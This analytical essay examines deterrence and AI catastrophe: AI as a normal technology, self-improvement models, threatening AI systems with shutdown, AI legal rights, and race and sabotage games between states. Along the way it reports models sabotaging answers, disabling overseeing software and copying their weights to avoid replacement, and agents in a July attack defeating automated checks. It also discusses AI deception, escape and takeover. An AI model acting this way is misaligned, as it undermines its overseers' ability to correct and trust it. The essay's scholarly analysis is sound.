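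The study's caution is useful because people often argue from "more intelligent" to "able to kill everyone" without explaining how. However, the three people on the team considered only dangers they already knew about, and a superintelligence might find others, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. That objection is fair, but it isn't evidence, because it would apply equally well whatever the team had found. The requirement that a system manage without people matters more. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI system that killed them would soon stop working, so a system that planned ahead would wait until robots could do those jobs. The study also barely covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

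Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies stopping AI development, because people value its benefits highly. He prefers measures that would help against several dangers at once, such as cutting nuclear arsenals and watching for new diseases.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They reject the idea that AI is a new species humanity must contain. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

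Their prediction rests on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and then people have to change how they work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to be redesigned to benefit from it. Progress is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers could not let them crash repeatedly in order to learn.

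They also think the thing to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. In their view, people have gained power more through tools than through better brains, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

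People who fear superintelligence usually assume that highly capable systems will become powerful, so they try to make sure the systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power. Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what its task requires, and fit automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong.

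They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that if a company sent a robot to fetch paper clips as fast as possible and it tried to steal them, the company would redesign it immediately, long before anyone put such a robot in charge of anything important. They accept that a system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they consider deception an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

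Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor do not put nuclear war in this category, because nobody can know in advance whether it will happen.

They also consider nuclear weapons a poor comparison, and suggest nuclear power as a better one for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build warheads but not unsafe power stations, because an accident would mostly hurt the country where it happened. Their analysis excludes military AI, which is a large exception in a comparison with nuclear weapons.

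They therefore want societies to become more resilient, with better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, whether they come from people or AI. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone else with weaker defences. They admit that making AI widely available could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever arrived.

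In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on how fast AI is improving. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They see making an AI system's goals safe as only one part of a broad defence. They also consider resilience the part that others neglect most.

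### Replies to the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor noted that hospitals and courts were slow to adopt complex AI. The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress. It argues that individuals did not wait for their institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that the most important of these are the AI companies themselves, which have the skill and motive to use each new model at once and face little regulation.

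This is a strong point against relying on slow adoption for safety. A developer may trust a system with its own computers on the first day, while a hospital may take ten years to trust the same system. The July attack came from agents under test, before any customer could decide whether to adopt them. The attack also weakens the claim that a dangerous system would fail harmless tests before anyone gave it a chance to do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that OpenAI had neglected precautions they recommend, such as strict limits on access.

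The AI Futures Project also doubts that human ability is close to the limit in forecasting or persuasion. The best human forecasters have improved considerably since the 1980s, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had just reached the limit. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but their prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests, which is harder than winning them over.

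The AI Futures Project accepts that controlling an AI through monitoring and restricted access works well against ordinary dangers and would buy time. But it compares a superintelligence to a hostile intelligence agency, against which a good password offers little protection. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about their own employees' loyalty.

The group is least persuaded by the category of speculative risk. Skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war, so that risk has no firm estimate either. Uncertainty is not a reason to act as if the risk were zero. In early 2020, many people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because it depended on unproven assumptions.

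That reply seems right about nuclear war, but it does not show that the risk from AI is high. The two sides disagree most about whether AI systems will stay close enough to human ability for ordinary precautions to work, which depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself.

### The dispute over rapid self-improvement

The AI Futures Project expects that some time between 2027 and 2035, each generation of AI systems will start building a better one. This is the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. Better systems do research faster, but further progress may also become harder, and whether the explosion happens depends on which effect is stronger.

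In a simple model, whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of the work, and that each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × *k* ÷ 2, so progress speeds up if *k* is below 2 and slows down if it is above 2. With *k* at 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and the total time never exceeds four years however many there are. Physical limits would end such a process, but perhaps not before the systems were far more capable than people. With *k* at 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months.

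The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that nobody has given good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility seriously, list his paper as possibly among the strongest against it. One of his arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. For decades chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but economists found that keeping this up in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

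The example is less damaging than it looks. Density doubled about 21 times over those roughly four decades, so an 18-fold rise in research means that each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last. In the model, *k* would be about 1.15, well below the dividing line. But the model assumes that each doubling makes the researchers twice as productive, and doubling the number of transistors does not make a machine twice as good at research, as Thorstad also stresses. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, steady improvements in performance have needed exponential growth in computing power.

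He also points to bottlenecks. If AI did 90% of the research a hundred times faster and the other 10% went no faster than before, research as a whole would go only about nine times faster. Large experiments need chips and electricity, which an AI system cannot produce by thinking alone. Even so, a ninefold speed-up would fit almost a decade of progress into a year.

The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Rendall and colleagues think the work coding agents already do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the loop. The rejected papers in the tests by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that AI still cannot do the whole job alone. The part it does worst could become the bottleneck.

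Yudkowsky and Soares are right to fear a sudden jump if one is possible, because people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake. But premise 3 could still be true without one. Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on very rapid escalation, and in Cotra's scenario AI systems gain control gradually as companies and governments come to depend on them. If Thorstad is right, people would have longer to find out whether their AI systems had the wrong goals, but the extra time would help only if they were still willing and able to switch the systems off.

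## Whether an AI system could itself be deterred

Switching an AI system off would stop it, and the threat of being switched off might deter it. According to Premise 4, such threats would fail against strong AI. A warhead has no aims, so nuclear threats were always directed at the people who could launch it, and governments understood fairly well what those people feared. If an AI system chooses its own actions, the threat has to deter the system itself.

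Deterrence can be useful only against an AI system that people cannot always control and that is not certain to defeat them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, concentrates on the wide range of systems that fit this description. These systems are roughly as capable as people, though they could be considerably less or more so. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in an all-out fight.

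### The conditions when the system decides

The victim of a missile attack could usually tell who had fired, but a cyberattack by an AI system might look like the work of a criminal gang or a foreign government. Even if investigators trace it to a particular model, thousands of copies of that model may be running for different customers. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies count as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate, in which case people could sensibly punish the model as a whole. If the copies have different aims, switching them all off would punish many that had done nothing, and a system that expects to suffer for what others do has less reason to behave.

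The political scientist Seva Gunitsky thinks that an AI system would have too little to lose to be deterred. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) starts from John Herz's 1957 observation that air power and nuclear weapons had removed the "hard shell" that states used to have. Each country in effect put itself up as collateral, because its enemies could destroy it if it attacked. A misaligned AI system has no territory, population, cities or industry to lose, no voters to answer to, and no struggle over who will lead it next.

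An enemy can bomb the buildings that AI systems run in. But people own those buildings, and Goldstein notes in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2026) that some may stand inside human cities. An attack on the system's "territory" could therefore kill many people. Gunitsky is right that the usual hostages are missing, but any system with a goal can lose its chance of achieving that goal, and a threat could target that instead.

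An AI system that can read every language should easily understand a threat, but it may find the threat harder to believe. If it had met hundreds of staged threats, it might mistake a real one for another test. People would also struggle to tell whether the threat had worked, because they can't yet read a system's plans from its inner workings.

An AI system that decides for itself by definition fails the condition that weapons act only on human orders. On the submarine B-59, Arkhipov could calm his captain because he saw the situation differently, but copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake. They may also act too fast for anyone to intervene, which would tempt people to install automatic cut-offs. These would sometimes respond to false alarms, as an automatic nuclear system might, but shutting down a data centre by mistake would do far less harm than starting a nuclear war.

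### Shutdown as a threat

The threat of shutdown can deter an AI system only if the system values its continuation, expects to be shut down if it misbehaves, and cannot escape shutdown. All three conditions are less likely to hold if the system can be copied.

A system may value its continuation only as a means to its goal. If another copy will carry on with the same goal, losing one copy does little to set back that goal. Gunitsky questions whether an agent has any survival instinct if its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can move to another server instantly, and whether sub-agents built for mindless tasks have one. An agent that will stop running in an hour anyway also has almost nothing to lose from a shutdown.

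Some evidence suggests that models will act to prevent their replacement. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the software overseeing them and copied what they took to be their own weights to other servers. The tests were artificial, so they provide little evidence of how often a deployed system would do the same. But they suggest that a system threatened with shutdown might try to evade the threat instead of behaving better.

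A single copy among thousands may also think nobody will notice what it does. Gunitsky doubts that some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face anticipated any punishment. Many of the agents did expect an automated check on how they had got their answers, so they looked for ways to defeat it.

Whether an AI system could escape deletion depends mostly on how many copies of it exist. Suppose that people have a 99% chance of finding and deleting any given copy. The threat of deletion is then formidable if there is only one copy, but if there are 500, each hidden separately, the chance of deleting them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But a copy does nothing until it runs, and the largest models need racks of advanced chips that few places have, so people who controlled those places would not have to find every copy.

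To deter an AI system, humans would also have to be willing to carry out their threat. According to a RAND report cited by Salib and Goldstein, stopping a rogue AI system might require shutting down the internet worldwide. This would cut off hospitals, banks and power companies, so a government might hesitate to do it, just as few people expected the United States to destroy the world over West Berlin. A shutdown will also do more harm as companies hand more of their work to AI.

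Even a believable threat will not deter an AI system that expects the penalty whatever it does. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* points out that deterrence, in Schelling's version, combines threats with assurances. Soviet leaders could expect their country to survive if they did not attack. An AI system has no such assurance, because companies routinely retire old models and the law lets them delete their own software. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will always want to replace a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. They compare the first system to a criminal who already faces execution and so loses nothing by committing another crime.

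A threat meant to deter an AI system from attacking could instead provoke it to attack. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) complains that most writers on AI risk worry about a machine that harms people while carrying out its task, and neglect the possibility that it might try to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence.

### How long AI will need people

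As long as an AI system needs human workers to run, it has a reason to keep people alive even without a threat of retaliation, because killing them would disable it.

An electricity grid without staff would probably fail within days or weeks. Chips last for years, but making new ones takes specialised factories with suppliers in many countries. To operate without people, an AI system would need robots that could mine, build and make repairs, including to one another.

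Salib and Goldstein do not expect people's general advantage in physical work to last very long. But they think people could remain better at an odd assortment of jobs for longer than most expect, perhaps because robots lack sensitive hands or because the training data is hard to get. Even one such job would keep an AI system dependent on people if nothing could run without that job. Nobody can reliably say when this dependence will end. It could last years if AI soon automates research, or decades if robots spread as slowly as electric motors did.

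An AI system's dependence on human workers would protect people less than it may seem to. The system would need engineers and miners, but not eight billion people, and it could pay, deceive or threaten the ones it needed. Its dependence would give it a reason to avoid human extinction but not to leave people in charge, and humanity's permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe.

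In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could give AI systems more to lose by building a "dead hand" modeled on the Soviet Perimeter system. It would destroy resources valuable to AI if AI ever took over. This would provide some of the collateral that Gunitsky finds missing. But a false alarm could destroy much of the world's computing capacity, and any system planning a takeover would try to disable the dead hand first.

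### Gunitsky's army

Gunitsky thinks the relationship between a government and its own army, which political scientists study, is a better model for AI than nuclear deterrence. An army is in some ways more capable than the civilians who command it, and a coup would be catastrophic for them. They cannot simply make it harmless, because the strength that makes it useful also makes a coup possible. Similarly, the abilities that make a capable AI system useful also make it dangerous.

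According to the theory Gunitsky draws on, soldiers decide whether to obey by weighing up whether their superiors will notice and punish disobedience. Dictators who are afraid of their officers promote loyal ones over competent ones, split up the chain of command and keep units from sharing information. This makes the army worse at fighting other countries, but the dictators accept that in order to stay in power. Gunitsky sees safety measures such as sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI, as the equivalent of these precautions. The safety measures protect people by limiting what the AI system can do.

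Based on the model, Goldstein recommends building AI systems with a wide range of designs, so that they think differently and find it hard to act together. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. This matters because agents did coordinate in the July attack.

An AI system is harder to control than an army in some respects and easier in others. Soldiers have families among the civilians, and many would refuse to fire on a crowd, which is one reason coups fail. A general also can't copy himself overnight. But a government can't put a general through ten thousand simulated coups and retrain him if it dislikes what he does, whereas AI developers can do something like this with their models.

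The army model still relies on deterrence. If obedience depends on how likely soldiers are to be caught and punished, a government has to make them expect a penalty for disobeying. The penalties are smaller than under mutual assured destruction and the supervision is constant, so a mistake need not end the world. This is an advantage as long as the AI system is weak enough to supervise.

### Why a deal might fail

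Governments and armies usually settle their disputes without fighting, and so do most rival countries. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off than fighting. In his account, rational leaders go to war mainly because they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AI systems of about human ability.

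For example, suppose that people and an AI system are dividing 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and give the other 80 to the winner. If the AI has a 10% chance of winning, war is worth 8 units to it and 72 to people. Any division that gives the AI between 8 and 28 units is better for both sides than war.

Now suppose that the AI thinks its chance of winning is 50%, while people still put it at 10%. The AI will demand at least 40 units and people will offer at most 28, so no deal is possible. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because nobody can convert a score on a test of AI ability into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been such a war to learn from. People might also be overconfident because they see AI systems as mere tools, and either side might bluff.

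Growth in an AI's power can cause a war even if both sides agree about each side's odds of winning. Suppose there are 100 units to divide in each of two years. A war in the first year would settle the division for both years and destroy 20 units in each. The AI's chance of winning is 10% in the first year but will be 90% in the second.

If people attack now, they can expect 72 units a year, or 144 over the two years. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 72 units next year, because it could then expect that much from a war. That would leave people with at most 28. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would get at most 128 in total, so they do better to attack.

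Both sides lose from an immediate war, which is worth only 16 units to the AI. The AI would rather promise to take 25 a year, which would give it 50 in total and people 150. But next year it could get at least 72 by threatening war, and no court or army could hold it to 25. Since people can foresee this, they have no reason to trust the promise. The AI can in turn foresee that people will attack, so it has a reason to hide its growth or strike first.

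Slower growth would make peace possible. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50%, people could get up to 160 units by waiting, compared with 144 by attacking. In this example, a deal is possible as long as the AI's chance next year stays below 70%. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. He fears that their abilities will otherwise grow in sudden jumps. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining power.

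An off-switch raises the same difficulty. A system that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute, so it could not count on people to keep what they promised in return. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the hill can then demand more. Compromise is also hard, because an off-switch either works or does not. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* lists indivisible issues like this as another, less important cause of war in Fearon's theory.

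Goldstein thinks a war would be hard to limit once it began. Countries at war sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities of its own to lose. With no AI civilians or AI cities, people would have nothing similar to spare in return. He suggests publishing a list of which cluster of computers would be destroyed in return for each human city, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Either would create the kind of collateral Gunitsky has in mind. But an AI state with its own power stations and factories would need people less, which might remove a stronger restraint than the one it added.

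### Legal rights as a substitute for trust

Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more profitable by giving AI systems some legal rights. They start from a game in which people and AI can each attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

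| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

Salib and Goldstein find a right not to be switched off an unreliable remedy, partly because people would bear the burden of it and AI systems would expect them to abandon it. The right also works only for some payoffs. To keep the peace, an obedient AI would have to get more than the 1,000 units it could gain by fighting, and people would have to get more than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone. That is possible if there are 5,000 units to share, but not if there are 3,999.

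They instead recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it would get from a successful surprise attack.

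They support this with evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The people in both cases had similar abilities and would continue to need one another, which may not be true of people and AI.

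Trade also doesn't remove the fear of a surprise attack. If an AI system expects people to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Peace therefore requires each side to trust that the other will trade. If a long future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If that future is worth 14,000, the threshold falls to 10%.

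Both sides must also be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out the tendency to value future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. In their model, though, endless trade at 3 units a round is worth more than 5,000 only if each round counts for more than 99.94% as much as the one before. A side could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer trade if it bargained daily, but by only about 0.7% if it bargained monthly. An AI system that expected people to betray it, or to stop being useful, would discount future trade heavily.

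Whether people would stay useful to AI systems depends on what those systems are short of. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI system short of chips might likewise save them for more valuable work and hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

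Goldstein's own work on bargaining raises the most serious difficulty. Owning property would let AI systems buy computers and become more powerful, which might speed up the shift in power that makes deals fail. He and Salib answer that trade increases the total wealth to be shared, so people have less reason to attack a rising partner. That helps if growth is gradual, but not much if the AI will soon be strong enough to take nearly everything, because trade would also increase the amount it could take.

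### Which systems a threat might restrain

Premise 4 is too strong for some AI systems. Deterrence has a reasonable chance of working on a system that is close to human ability, needs people to keep it running and has a limited goal. For instance, a system seeking computing time for a research project might lose all of it in a failed revolt and could get most of it by working. People could offer it a bargain worth keeping and would have a fair chance of stopping it if it broke the terms.

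A threat can deter an AI system only if carrying it out would interfere with the system's goals. If an agent's only goal is to pass today's test, the threat of deletion next week would not deter it, but the threat of failing the test might be a strong deterrent. Developers would need to know the system's goal to choose an effective threat, and they cannot reliably infer that goal from how they trained it.

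Premise 4 looks right about a superintelligence that could run its own power stations and chip factories, since people would have little left to threaten it with or offer it. It is also right about some much weaker systems, because threats would do little to restrain a short-lived agent with no stake in the future, a system with copies running beyond anyone's reach, or one that expected to be deleted however well it behaved.

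A single system could also outgrow the threats that once restrained it. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for four decades without finding a way to escape retaliation, but an AI system might escape human control after a few years of improvement. If it planned ahead, it would behave well until then, and observers could easily mistake this for good intentions.

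## Whether states could deter one another from building superintelligence

If governments deterred one another from building a superintelligence, nobody would have to deter the system itself. Threats are better suited to a government than to an AI system because a government has cities to lose and a known location, and officials in Washington and Beijing already understand nuclear deterrence. But a government may pursue superintelligence because it fears a rival will build it first, and a threat could frighten it into moving faster.

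### Why a shared disaster might not slow a race

Tan contrasts the nuclear first strike, which becomes less attractive as the damage from retaliation grows, with a race between two countries to deploy AGI. The first country to deploy wins a prize V if its system is safe, and the other gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, it ruins both. With a probability π that the system is safe, a cost I of deploying it and damage D to each country from a disaster, the expected payoffs are:

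- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the country that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the country that lets its rival deploy

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country should then deploy whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a disaster would do 1,000 worth of harm to each country, and the system has an even chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth 50 − 500 − 10, or −460. Letting the rival deploy is worth −500. Both results are terrible, but deploying first is better by 40, so each country tries to go first. If the harm from a disaster doubles to 2,000, the payoffs become −960 and −1,000, and the difference is still 40.

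With the same numbers, a country under mutual assured destruction does better not to attack. A first strike with an even chance of success is also worth −460, but not attacking keeps the peace and is worth 0.

In this example, a prize above 20 is enough to make a country deploy before a rival does. The prize would have to exceed 1,020 for deployment to be worth the risk in its own right. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a country in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, and doubling D moves the upper threshold to 2,020 and leaves the lower one at 20. (The paper writes the gap as the lower threshold minus the upper one, but the quantity that grows with D is the upper minus the lower.)

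A country may also believe that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. If it gives the rival's system only a 40% chance of being safe, letting the rival deploy is worth −600, and the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 140. Because the damage no longer cancels out, doubling D raises the advantage further, to 240. The people most worried about a disaster could then have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

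All of this assumes that the rival will deploy. If both countries wait, both get 0, which is far better than −460. If a country thinks its rival will deploy with probability q, waiting is worth −500q, and deploying first is better only if q is above 0.92. If D doubles, q has to be above 0.96. A worse disaster therefore gives any government that is unsure what its rival will do more reason to wait.

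Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so each side can assume the other will accelerate. On this view, even a serious AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence what its rival does. For example, an American programme to win at any cost would give China a good reason to start its own. They also doubted, in 2025, that the two countries were yet in such a race.

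Tan's other strong assumption is that coming second is worth nothing. In the example above, neither country would gain by going first if the second could expect 40% of the prize. The second country might get a share because it still had nuclear weapons. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, losing the race would be much less frightening, and Tan's two countries would have less reason to gamble.

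Tan suggests a treaty that obliges the winner to share the gains. But a country that had just become dominant would have little reason to keep its promise, a problem Fearon identified in bargaining before wars. Another suggestion is a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys an unsafe system. In Tan's formula, a deposit of 80 would cancel the advantage of going first in the example. Making each developer account for the full damage to both countries would take a deposit of 2,000, twice the loss to one country if it were ruined, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit might work on companies, but it is hard to see who could collect one from the United States or China.

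### When a large danger makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar game. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI, and a country that accelerates is more likely to be first than a careful one. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c.

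Let A be the payoff for coming first, B the payoff for coming second, and x the chance, below one half, that a careful country beats an accelerating one. A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, although both would prefer that neither did. If c is larger, neither country gains by accelerating while the other is careful.

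Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one, and the shared loss is 500. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is careful** | 50 | −480 |
| **Country accelerates** | −420 | −450 |

A country does better by being careful if its rival is careful, but loses less by accelerating if its rival accelerates, so mutual care and a race are both stable. The loss of 500 is included in both figures in the right-hand column, so it cancels, as it does in Tan's model.

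The two models disagree less than they seem to, because Tan assumes that countries have stopped expecting restraint from each other, while Abraham and colleagues assume that they might still expect it. With the numbers in the table, a country should be careful unless it is more than 94% sure that its rival will accelerate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because each side would rather hold back if the other did. Neither has to act against its own interest, but each needs evidence of what the other is doing.

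Both governments also have to believe the danger is large. If the shared loss were 20 instead of 500, a country that accelerated against a careful rival would gain 30 and lose 20, so careful development would no longer be stable. A president whose advisers considered misaligned AI a fantasy would act as if the loss were close to zero. Abraham and colleagues also assume that careful development causes none of this loss, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares would reject.

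Restraint may become harder as AGI gets closer. In a version of the game with many rounds, the two countries earn profits from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 20 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Careful development by both is stable if being careful earns a country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 10. Being careful might earn more if customers pay extra for reliable products, but companies usually hurry because speed is profitable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

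### The threat of sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project could also attack it. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If both sides could do this and knew it, they argued, neither would dare try to build superintelligence.

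The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. This is how I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would begin. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that other countries could treat an attempt to start one as an act of war.

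The response would begin with small, secret attacks, such as spoiling a training run. If the project continued, the attacker could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps would give the other side several chances to stop.

MAIM borrows from MAD the idea that two rivals are safer if each stays open to attack. The superpowers limited their missile defences in 1972 for the same reason. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. The MAIM proposal would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

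Under MAD, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's work before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is awkward for a policy meant to keep the peace between nuclear powers, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Tan's example shows why sabotage could be tempting even if it often failed. A country that expects its rival to deploy gets −460 if it races and −500 if it doesn't. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping the rival, which would bring both countries back to 0. Its expected value is then −250, before counting the risk of war. A 10% chance of a war valued at −1,000 lowers this to −350, which is still better than racing, but a 30% chance lowers it to −550, which is worse. The choice therefore depends heavily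 on how well sabotage works and how likely it is to start a war, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### Where to draw the line

A missile launch is unmistakable, but companies automate AI research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. A government watching for automated research would have to decide how much of it to tolerate.

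*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also objects that a line drawn at fully automated research could leave almost no room for error, because some people think an intelligence recursion could go too fast for anyone to detect it and respond. But an earlier line would be hard to define, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, in ways they did not foresee.

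Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid.

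They are right that a vague threat can deter. Few people in 1960 could have said exactly which Soviet move against West Berlin would start a nuclear war, and Schelling thought this uncertainty was useful. The power grid is weaker evidence, because rivals may not have wanted to attack it. A vague threat is also less effective at stopping something every large AI company is already doing than at preventing an act nobody has yet tried.

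### Whether sabotage would stop a project

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis doubts that an attacker could do more than slow a rival down. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A worm aimed at AI chips would have to spread through different kinds of hardware under different owners, and the operators could stop it by turning off the power. Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which players acted as the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen this stop AI development, even when they used missiles. He admits that the sample of games is small.

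A country six months behind its rival would gain a great deal by delaying the rival's programme for six months. The gain would be much smaller for a country with no programme of its own, or if the rival used the delay to move its computers underground.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government threatened with sabotage loses its AI project whether it gives in or is successfully sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Nuclear deterrence gave a country a reason to hold back, because it kept its cities if it didn't strike first and expected to lose them if it did.

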